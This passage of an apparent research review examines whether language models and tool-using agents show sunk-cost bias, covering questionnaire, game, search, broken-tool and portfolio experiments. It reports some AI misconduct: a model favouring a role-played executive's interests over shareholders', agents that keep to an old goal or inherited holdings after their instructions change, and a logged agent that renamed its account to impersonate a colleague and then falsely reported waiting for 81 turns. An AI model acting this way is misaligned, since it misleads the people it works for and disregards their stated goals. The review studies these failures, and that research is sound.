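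The two patch-leaving experiments do not isolate the effect of past spending. Li, Louie and colleagues (2025) came closer, but did not fully isolate it either. In *RNNs reveal a new optimal stopping rule in sequential sampling for decision-making*, they trained agents to decide which of two targets was correct. At each step, an agent could choose a target, earning 1 point if it was correct, or pay between 0.01 and 0.05 points for another piece of evidence. In one version the agent could take as many samples as it liked, and in the other it had to decide within ten steps.

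In both versions, the agents settled for weaker evidence in the first few steps, when they had taken few samples. Li, Louie and colleagues found the same pattern in a near-optimal policy that they calculated by looking one step ahead, so it does not necessarily mean that agents find it easier to stop when they have invested little. The way they measured evidence may also explain part of the pattern. They averaged the evidence the agents had at the moment of choice, and a single sample could provide at most 0.8 units on their scale, so an agent that chose after one sample could not have had more.

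The version without a time limit would allow a better test. Each new sample costs the same and is equally informative on average, so an agent's prospects depend only on its total evidence, not on how many samples provided it. An experimenter could give a trained agent the same total evidence in either three or eight samples, without letting it stop early, and then compare how often it chose to take another.

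## Questionnaire experiments on language models

Researchers can ask a language model the questions that psychologists ask people, such as what it would do next in a story about a failing project. The answers are relevant to reinforcement learning because developers usually use it to train these models. A model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward it for answers that human raters prefer or for correct solutions.

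*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces language models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining on human text. A model that shows a sunk-cost effect may therefore have learned it from people's writing, in which case the effect would tell us little about how training on rewards changes an agent.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the independent researcher Joy Bose points out that training text describes the classic psychology experiments and their expected results in detail. A model that gives the typical human answer may have a human-like tendency, but it may also have recognised the experiment and supplied the expected result, or repeated a memorised answer. A model that gives the economist's answer may likewise be repeating its training text, because textbooks advise readers to ignore sunk costs. It could give that advice in a questionnaire but fail to follow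 it during a long task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, eight of nine models did change strategy less often after a series of dead-end searches.

Another difficulty is that the model usually loses nothing by giving either answer. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which is not about sunk costs, reports that 37.5 per cent of simulated agents followed a human preference when they lost nothing by doing so, and that fewer did so as the loss grew. A hypothetical question may therefore exaggerate how far a model would imitate people when it had something to lose.

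### Staw's investment task

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model, on Staw's investment task in 2,000 trials. The table shows how much of the final $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the earlier investment.

| Who chose the division | How it had done | Average new money it received |
|---|---|---|
| The model | badly | $4.65 million |
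| The model | well | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | badly | $5.18 million |
| A predecessor | well | $14.19 million |

Contrary to both of Staw's findings, the model gave less to a division that had done badly, and slightly less still if it had chosen that division itself.

Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment", which is plausible but hard to prove. Armstrong and colleagues' objection that the case gives too little information also applies. The model may have backed whichever division was doing well, as the Polish speakers did when Białek and colleagues repeated the experiment. It may also have recognised a famous case, because the prompts kept Staw's two divisions and set the story in 1967 and 1972. As in Staw's experiment, the past investment was always $10 million, so the result can't show how the amount already spent affects the decision.

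In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now planned either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. The model never endorsed reinvesting in a failing division. However, Barkett and colleagues describe it as endorsing a move out of a failing division only 12.6 per cent of the time, and a move out of a successful one 85.8 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the model's own decisions, in which it moved most of the money away from failing divisions and left most of it with successful ones. The scoring may not have measured what the description suggests, so these trials add little evidence.

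### Pairs of models and personal stakes

The model appeared much less rational when it discussed the decision with another copy of itself. Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages about a failing division that the copies had funded. The pair escalated their commitment in 46.2 per cent of 249 trials when one copy played a vice-president with the final say and the other an assistant, and in 99.2 per cent of 251 trials when they were equals who had to decide together.

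Some of the published figures for this experiment must be wrong. The average share of the money that went to consumer products, one of the two divisions, is listed as 0.462 for the unequal pairs, 0.992 for the equal pairs and 0.487 overall. The two groups had almost the same number of trials, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The first two figures also match the escalation rates exactly, which suggests that somebody copied them into the wrong column.

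Even if the escalation rates are right, past spending can't explain the difference between them, because every pair had already spent the same $10 million. Two models that are both inclined to agree might settle on whatever one of them proposes first. The experiment included no trials in which the division had done well or the pair had spent less, so we don't know whether equal pairs would have stuck with a division regardless of its performance or their past spending.

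In the last experiment, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was now declining while a rival division gained ground. The character had stock options that depended on the declining division, and faced a divorce, a child's college fees, and the possible loss of job and reputation. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division 68.95 per cent on average. It gave that division at least 60 per cent in 97.45 per cent of 2,000 trials.

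This result probably has more to do with a conflict of interest than with sunk cost. Suppose that $1 million would earn the company $0.9 million in the declining division and $1.2 million in the other, but that only the declining division's results affect the value of the vice-president's options. The company would want to fund the other division, but the vice-president would gain from funding the declining one. A newcomer with the same options and bills would have the same reason to favour the declining division, despite having invested nothing in it. The minister who continues a doomed project to avoid blame has a similar conflict of interest.

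A company that used such a model would still have reason to worry, because the model put the character's interests ahead of the shareholders'. But to test whether past investment affected the model's answers, an experimenter would have to change only how much the vice-president had already put into the division and keep the options, the debts and the job the same. Barkett and colleagues had no such control group and compared the model's answers with an even split. Their prompt also told the model to weigh the choice as a leader confronting sunk costs, which could have suggested how the character should behave.

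### Labelled and disguised questions

Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to decide whether to continue or abandon a project. To vary past spending, Bose included a sentence about money already invested in only some of the prompts.

Bose also varied the prompts to test whether the model's answers depended on the situation or on psychology learned in training. Labelled prompts named the effect under study, while disguised prompts presented the same question as routine work. Some prompts used the textbook scenario, and others used invented projects that were less likely to be in the training data. Prompts could also include a sentence giving the model an agreeable ("warm, cooperative") or sceptical personality.

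These variations make twelve combinations. Past investment made no difference in nine of them, and a difference of at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. All three involved the sceptical personality, and in two of them the model continued slightly less often after an investment. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

The labels changed this model's behaviour in other experiments. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity test, the other participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never agreed with them when the prompt was disguised, but agreed 83.3 per cent of the time when the prompt was labelled as a replication of Asch's study. If Bose had used only labelled prompts, the model would have seemed highly conformist. In the sunk-cost experiment, labelling the prompt did not lead the model even to imitate the human effect.

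The null result is weak evidence against a bias, because the prompt stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A biased model could still have given the right answer every time. Suppose that the log-odds of continuing are −8 when nothing has been spent, and that past spending adds 2. The chance of continuing then rises from 0.03 to 0.25 per cent, and 160 responses would most likely show no sign of the change. If the two options had been equally good, the same bias would have raised the chance from 50 to 88 per cent. A better test would include projects where quitting and continuing are about equally attractive. It could also record the model's probabilities, as in the test of Jev.

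The comparison with people is also inexact. The 35-point figure summarises earlier studies that used other questions, and nobody gave Bose's prompts to human participants. If the prompt reveals the answer, people might also show a smaller effect on it.

### Larger sets of bias tests

Several research groups have tested many biases at once, usually with a small part of the test devoted to sunk costs. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 pairs of questions about management decisions. The two questions in a pair differ only in the detail that is supposed to trigger the bias. If a₁ and a₂ are the model's answers to them, the score in its usual form is

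k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias that people show. Scores run from −1 to 1.

On escalation of commitment, GPT-4o scored 0.12, compared with 0.60 for anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and 0.48 for framing (being swayed by how a choice is worded). GPT-4o could have scored about 0.12 while still leaning towards quitting, for example if its intention to continue averaged 22 per cent in one version and 25 per cent in the other. GPT-4o also wrote the details of the scenarios, which may have affected its results.

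Malberg and colleagues also found that the models, on average, had a strong bias in the opposite direction to investors' reluctance to sell losing shares. The models also tended to prefer change to the status quo. Both findings fit o4-mini's readiness to take money from failing divisions, and suggest that some models might drop a losing project too soon.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CogBias* that Malberg and colleagues found models recommending that failing projects continue once the question mentions sunk costs, even when the expected value favours abandonment. GPT-4o's score gives little support for so strong a claim. The *CogBias* experiment reuses Malberg and colleagues' questions on three models but averages the results across all 30 biases. On average, the details meant to trigger a bias shifted the models' answers by between −2.7 and −7.7 points on a 100-point scale.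 Sunk cost is only one of these biases, and different biases can push answers in different directions, so the average doesn't show whether past spending made the models more likely to continue.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases. Telling the models to think carefully and consider only the facts and expected outcomes lowered their accuracy on these questions by 4.4 points. Changing the models' internal activity directly worked better, reducing judgement biases by about 28 per cent in two models. However, changes in random directions worked nearly as well, so the reduction may not depend much on having found where a model represents a bias. The method also lowered one model's score on tests of its other abilities by 19 points.

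A 2026 study by Pagliaro, which Bose summarises, found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. Prompt wording was the largest source of uncertainty for most of the eleven biases the study covered. Results from a single scenario therefore deserve some suspicion, whether or not they show an effect.

Models are also poor at predicting which people will honour sunk costs. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had six models answer a questionnaire in place of particular people. On the sunk-cost question, the models' answers were practically uncorrelated with those of the people they stood in for, with correlations between −0.044 and 0.044. So even a model that gave the average human answer would not necessarily have learned what makes a person give it.

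### Persisting with a goal

These experiments all involve one decision, or at most a few. For a 2024 study of people, Eleanor Holton and colleagues designed a game that requires many decisions in a row. The player earns a point by filling a fishing net with one kind of animal (crabs, octopuses or fish). On each turn the game offers a different number of each, and the player chooses one kind. The numbers offered drift over time, with occasional sudden jumps. Choosing the same animal again adds to the net, but switching to another empties it before the new catch goes in.

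Suppose a net holds 20 animals and a player has caught 9 crabs. The game now offers 2 crabs or 6 octopuses a turn, and the player expects this to continue. Finishing with crabs would take six more turns, while throwing them back and starting again with octopuses would take four, so the player should switch. If the game offered 4 crabs a turn, finishing would take only three turns and the player should carry on. As with the spadefuls in the digging task, the crabs already caught matter only as progress toward a full net, and the turns it took to catch them are the sunk cost.

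Holton's group found that people keep collecting the same animal long after they should have switched. To measure this, the researchers used a computer to search possible future turns and calculate how much better it would be to switch than to stay. A player's *indifference point* is the size of this advantage at which the player is equally likely to switch or stay. A perfect player has an indifference point of 0. A positive number means the player persists too long, and a negative number means the player gives up too early.

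In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and ran each of five models on it 40 times.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
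| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to measure | fewer than people | too few switches to measure |

Three models with a measurable indifference point persisted too long, and GPT-5 did so more than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most extreme, switching once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the rest. The game listed the offers in random order, so Claude was not just picking the first option. Centaur, which its developers had trained on the results of psychology experiments to behave like people, gave up too early. It also often failed to name one of the available options, so its result may reflect general confusion.

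GPT-5 seems to have filled about two fewer nets than people because it persisted too long. Qwen3 32B had almost the same indifference point as people but filled four or five fewer nets, at least partly because it picked the wrong animal more often when it switched. Its similar indifference point therefore doesn't mean that it played in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to people on all three measures, but Holton's data were public, and Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini had seen them in training.

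These results are good evidence of over-persistence in several language models, but they don't show that sunk cost was the reason. A player who plans only one or two turns ahead may not see that starting again would be better. Some models may also simply tend to repeat their choices. In the main experiment of the same study, players chose which of six potions to try to brew and had no partly filled net to lose. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54 per cent of the time, Gemini 53 per cent, and GPT-5 and Claude 93 per cent. Claude did this although it got the recipe right in only 7 per cent of its attempts. Centaur repeated its choice least, at 35 per cent, and was also the quickest to give up in the fishing game. Qwen does not fit this pattern, since it repeated its choice 94 per cent of the time but persisted no more than people in the fishing game.

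A small change would turn the fishing game into a matched-future comparison. An experimenter could give a model a history in which catching 9 crabs took either three or eight turns, then make the same offers in both cases. If the model were more likely to stay with crabs after eight turns, and the slower history did not change its predictions about later offers, past effort would be influencing its choice.

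## Experiments with language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent that rereads its past work before each step might continue a useless line of search even if it ignores sunk costs in a questionnaire, as the model in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* did. Two experiments from late 2026 examined this directly. In one, agents began with a history of dead-end searches, and in the other, their search tool stopped working.

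### A history of dead ends

For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services wrote research questions about invented people and organisations. One asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead from the event to its curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. A second trail starts from the event's organising committee and ends at Meridian Analytics, a company unrelated to the answer.

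Some agents began with an empty record. Others began with a record of ten searches along the second trail, which the researchers had inserted as if the agent had made them. Because a long record might distract an agent whatever it contains, a third group began with a record of almost the same length, containing ten searches for unrelated documents. Every agent could then make 12 tool calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted a change of strategy if at least one new search returned mostly documents that served the productive approach.

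All nine models changed strategy in every trial when they began with an empty record. The other two groups did so at these rates:

| Model | After neutral history | After dead-end history | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
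| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

The drop in how often agents change strategy is statistically significant for every model except MiniMax. Qwen3-Next is an outlier because two dead-end searches were enough to make it change strategy much less often. Some of the drop may come from agents stopping too soon, since an agent that reads the dead-end history and immediately gives a wrong answer also counts as not changing strategy.

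### Whose work it was

If past effort makes an agent persist with a line of search, its own effort should presumably do so more than someone else's. In Staw's experiment, students gave more money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Xiao and Yu tested this in agents by giving them a written summary of the dead-end steps. In one version they told the agent that it had done this work, and in the other that a previous assistant had.

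None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often it changed strategy after its own work versus someone else's. Qwen3-Next changed strategy 8 points less often after someone else's work, the opposite of what ownership would predict, but the difference was not significant.

This is moderate evidence against the idea that agents were protecting their own investment. For most models, the narrow confidence intervals suggest that the agent changed strategy in nearly every trial under either wording, which left little room for a difference. Qwen3-Next had more room for one, but still showed no sign that ownership mattered in the expected direction.

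The content of the history could also explain why the agents persist, without any sunk-cost bias. The dead-end history contains names and leads that look like progress, while the neutral one has nothing to follow up. The agents were also told to continue from where they had left off, which after ten searches on the wrong trail encourages them to stay on it. Someone who received the same leads in a note, without having done any of the searches, might follow them too.

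Another experiment by Xiao and Yu shows that a misleading hint can lower an agent's accuracy even when the agent has done no prior work. Before the agent began searching, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 34 points for Qwen3-Next. Luna mostly failed to bring up the documents that contradicted the user.

Xiao and Yu varied the length of the dead-end history, but longer histories also contained more misleading material. A matched-future comparison would instead give two agents the same misleading leads, one after two searches and the other after ten.

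### Searching with a broken tool

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a search tool keeps returning nothing useful. The questions came from HotpotQA, a public collection in which each answer depends on facts from two articles. An agent had eight actions, and could use each to search ten paragraphs, look up a keyword or finish with an answer. It failed if it used all eight without answering. A failed search returned a paragraph from another question.

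On some questions the tool never worked. On others it worked throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down at the third result. An agent does badly if it gives up on the tool after one bad result when the tool would have recovered, or if it keeps using it when it stays broken.

After each result, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation whether the result had been useful, so the agent itself never saw the question. Every model whose judgments they recorded rated a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Most of the models could also tell when a result was relevant, so they were not rating everything useless.

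After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7 per cent of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered one out of 292, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one out of 284. But when the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, since it could often answer without searching.

Continuing was usually a mistake. For the three smallest general-purpose models, answering after the fifth useless result succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time. Overestimating the chance of success explains only part of why models continued. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering at once.

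The basic instructions did not mention the eight-action limit or the penalty for not answering, so another search may have seemed harmless.

### What makes an agent stop

An agent that always answers on its sixth action will seem to be responding to failure, because by then it has seen more failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories at the same step. In one, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Their *time-matched contrast* is

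Δ = P(answer | all useless) − P(answer | an earlier result useful),

averaged over decisions after three to six results, leaving out the final action.

Suppose that after five results, agents answer 30 per cent of the time if all five were useless and 10 per cent if an earlier one was useful. Then Δ is +0.20, and the agents are responding to the run of failures. An agent that always answers on its sixth action does so whatever the earlier results were, so its Δ is 0. A negative Δ means that agents answer more often after finding something useful, which can be sensible.

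Zhang and colleagues then changed the instructions to state the number of actions left, set a penalty of 0.05 points per call against 1 point for a correct answer, or tell the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Finally, they enforced that rule by having the program that runs the agent remove the search actions after the fifth useless result.

| Model | Δ, basic instructions | Budget stated | Budget and price stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
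|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

Stating the budget made the three smaller models answer more often, but mostly on their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models moved their answers to the sixteenth action and made about twice as many calls to a failing tool, but did not succeed more often. The price made little further difference to them. Two models partly followed the stated rule. Even when a running count of useless results was shown at every step, the smaller models did not stop based on it.

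An agent's results can improve even if it doesn't respond to evidence about whether its tool is working. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 66 per cent of questions when it knew the price of a call, compared with 61 per cent under the enforced rule and 52 per cent with neither. But at the same step, it was about as likely to answer when the tool had been failing from the start as when it had only recently begun to fail.

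The enforced rule produces a positive Δ by design, so its effect on success is more informative. Averaged over the six kinds of tool behaviour, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents also stopped at the same point when the budget doubled.

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without any special instructions, it answered 69 of 100 questions on which the tool never worked. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. But on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had taken effect in a separate run, the unaided agent used up all its actions. The rule raised its success with a permanently broken tool from 40 to 51 per cent.

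Some agents kept using the broken tool even when they had a working alternative. Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup search that always worked. The two Qwen3 models usually switched to it quickly. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup on only 17 per cent of questions, and its success rate was 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the main tool worked.

### Why this does not show a sunk-cost effect

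These agents over-persisted, but we cannot use Δ to determine whether past spending was the reason. Δ compares agents that have made the same number of calls but seen different evidence, whereas a matched-future comparison would vary past spending and hold future prospects fixed. An agent with a strong sunk-cost bias could therefore have the same Δ as one with none.

Comparing early and late steps doesn't solve the problem either. Qwen2.5-7B answered in 34 per cent of decisions after one or two failed results, but in only 2 per cent after four or five. That looks like growing reluctance to quit, but attrition bias could produce the same pattern if the model is more likely to answer some questions than others. Llama-3.1-8B almost never answered at either stage, which is consistent with an agent that has not learned to stop by answering.

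In a better test, the experimenter would tell every agent that the search tool has broken permanently. Some agents would have a record of two failed calls and others of six, with the same number of actions left. The extra failures would give agents no new information about the tool, so if agents answered less often after six failures than after two, the calls already made would be the likely reason. The experimenter would still have to rule out the simpler explanation that language models tend to copy what they have just read.

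*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this effect in small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It compares the probability of writing the call before the first attempt with the probability after the failure is on record. The error message can make the model less likely to repeat the call, but seeing the call in the record makes it more likely to. The second effect is larger than the first by a median factor of 7, and by a factor of 106 in the most extreme case. On this account, the model would be equally likely to repeat an expensive failed call and a free one, provided that the text was the same.

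Some other agents rarely repeat a call exactly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5 to 22.2 per cent of faults, depending on the kind of fault, but repeated an identical call in only 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of trials. When they retried, they usually changed the request, which is often the right response to a temporary fault.

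### Training agents to recover or stop

Search-R1 is a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine, partly on HotpotQA itself. In the broken-tool experiment, it searched until its actions ran out on 45 per cent of the questions where the tool never worked, which suggests that such training does not teach agents when to give up on a source. On another 27 per cent, it answered from memory after only one or two searches.

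Compared at the same step, Search-R1 was no more likely to answer when the tool had been failing for longer. Zhang and colleagues had to base this comparison on actual failures rather than the agent's own judgments, because it also called 89 per cent of genuine results useless. The enforced rule raised Search-R1's average success by 2.4 points. Rewarding correct answers did not teach this agent when to abandon a broken tool, but a result from one agent doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach that skill. An agent that rarely encounters broken tools in training has little chance to learn it.

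In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) modified customer-service tasks so that tools failed and the agent had to retry the same tool, switch to an equivalent one, or recognise that no tool would work and refer the problem to someone else. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these tasks by reinforcement learning, with written advice about how to recover. When the model was tested without the advice on new tasks with failing tools, training raised its success rate from 20.1 to 26.4 per cent. The untrained model reached 36.9 per cent when it had the advice and could update it from earlier tasks, and the trained model reached 40.8 per cent with advice.

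The reward for a completed task of n steps was

max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 12)),

with a penalty for repeating identical calls. A task completed in 22 steps therefore earned 0.8. For an unfinished task, the agent earned 0.3 times the share of the required actions it had carried out, again with the penalty for repetition.

This reward gives an agent an incentive to finish quickly, but no incentive to give up on an impossible task. If an agent has carried out half of the required actions and every remaining tool is blocked, it earns 0.15 whether it stops now or makes 20 more varied and useless calls. Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might have taught the agent to stop too soon. They therefore do not claim that their agent learned when to stop, and they warn that training for persistence could lead to excessive retrying on real services.

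*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a related method that interrupts training when a tool call fails, adds simulated feedback about the error and has the model try several ways to recover. It improved Qwen3-8B's error recovery by 5.7 per cent on a test of tool use. The method is meant to keep small models from getting stuck in repetitive loops, so the result measures recovery from errors, not whether a model will abandon a project that can't succeed.

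### Quitting too early

Several changes that made agents stop sooner also made them miss answers they could have found. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it could answer from its own knowledge, it often stopped searching at once. On 55 per cent of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any genuine result.

Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B. When the tool was permanently broken, the model answered 97 per cent of the questions in a mode where it reasons at length before acting, up from 11 per cent. But when the tool recovered after two failures, it answered 47 per cent of the questions before it received a genuine result. Its average success across the four tool behaviours tested still rose from 46 to 54 per cent, because it could answer many of the questions from memory. Answering early would have done more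 harm on questions that it could not answer from memory.

Even the enforced rule can stop an agent too soon. In a test outside the main experiment, where the tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41 to 20 per cent. The right number of failures to tolerate depends on how often tools recover.

Xiao and Yu ran an exploratory test in which agents made all their own searches, but the first five pages of results favoured the dead end. Qwen3-Next, the model that the inserted history had affected most, reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs and then changed strategy in 24 of those. If it ended the other 175 runs by answering, its main problem was answering too soon. Claude Opus 5 reached a normal search in 199 runs and changed strategy in 85 per cent of those, so some agents can pursue a dead end through their own searches and still usually abandon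 it.

### Shares that agents fail to sell

Experiments on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given, include a case that resembles an investor's reluctance to sell. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. In one version, the agent first had to make a profit and later minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Its instructions told it to sell the high-emission shares when the goal changed.

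The researchers scored buying the wrong shares with new money separately from keeping the old ones. Agents generally did worse on the second measure. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong shares after the change, but it kept more of its old shares the longer the first phase had lasted.

A longer first phase means more past investment, so this could be a sunk-cost effect, but it also means the record contains more examples of the agent pursuing the old goal. Arike and colleagues tested what mattered by replacing parts of the record. Meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift in most cases. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random sentences, models produced more of the wrong behaviour as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that the models were imitating the pattern in the record, although most of the correlations supporting this were not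 significant.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones do better in the original task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made the task harder by having newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had kept following the old goal. They also reversed the order of the goals, so the agent was told to pursue low emissions first and then profit. After a 32-step first phase, most of the newer models identified the current goal and spent new money on profitable shares, but failed to sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps.

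The newer models had not bought those shares, so a bias toward their own past decisions is an unlikely explanation. Unclear instructions were part of the problem for at least one model, GPT-5-mini, which did much better in a related test when it was told explicitly that the money available to invest included its current holdings.

The money spent on a share is also not entirely sunk, because the agent can sell at the current price and lose only the difference from what it paid. An experimenter could test for sunk costs by giving agents identical portfolios with the same current value and varying the recorded purchase price, but neither study did this.

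Menon and colleagues tested models on histories the models had produced themselves. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models changed course immediately. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting also adapted well. The models that failed may not have detected the edit, in which case they would have had no apparent reason to abandon the profit goal.

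### Contrary evidence in recorded failures

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which 95 failed runs went wrong. The runs came from public collections rather than controlled experiments, and all were by systems in which several agents work together. The first error typically came about 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on the contradiction in 88 per cent of those cases, or roughly 60 of the 95 runs.

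In one reported example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The long wait may not be evidence of sunk-cost bias, because the agent apparently believed that Turner had received the question, and a new agent with the same false belief might have waited just as long.

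These figures do not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Wang and colleagues selected failed runs, and runs in which an agent noticed and corrected its mistake would often have succeeded and been left out. A language model annotated the runs, with one copy reading each, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 records. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, the first error the model identified came before the step those people considered decisive, which is possible if the model and the people were looking for different things.

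The annotations also include a judgment about whether restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have saved the run. The answer was yes for 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would probably have followed again, so erasing the record of what it had spent since the error would not have helped.
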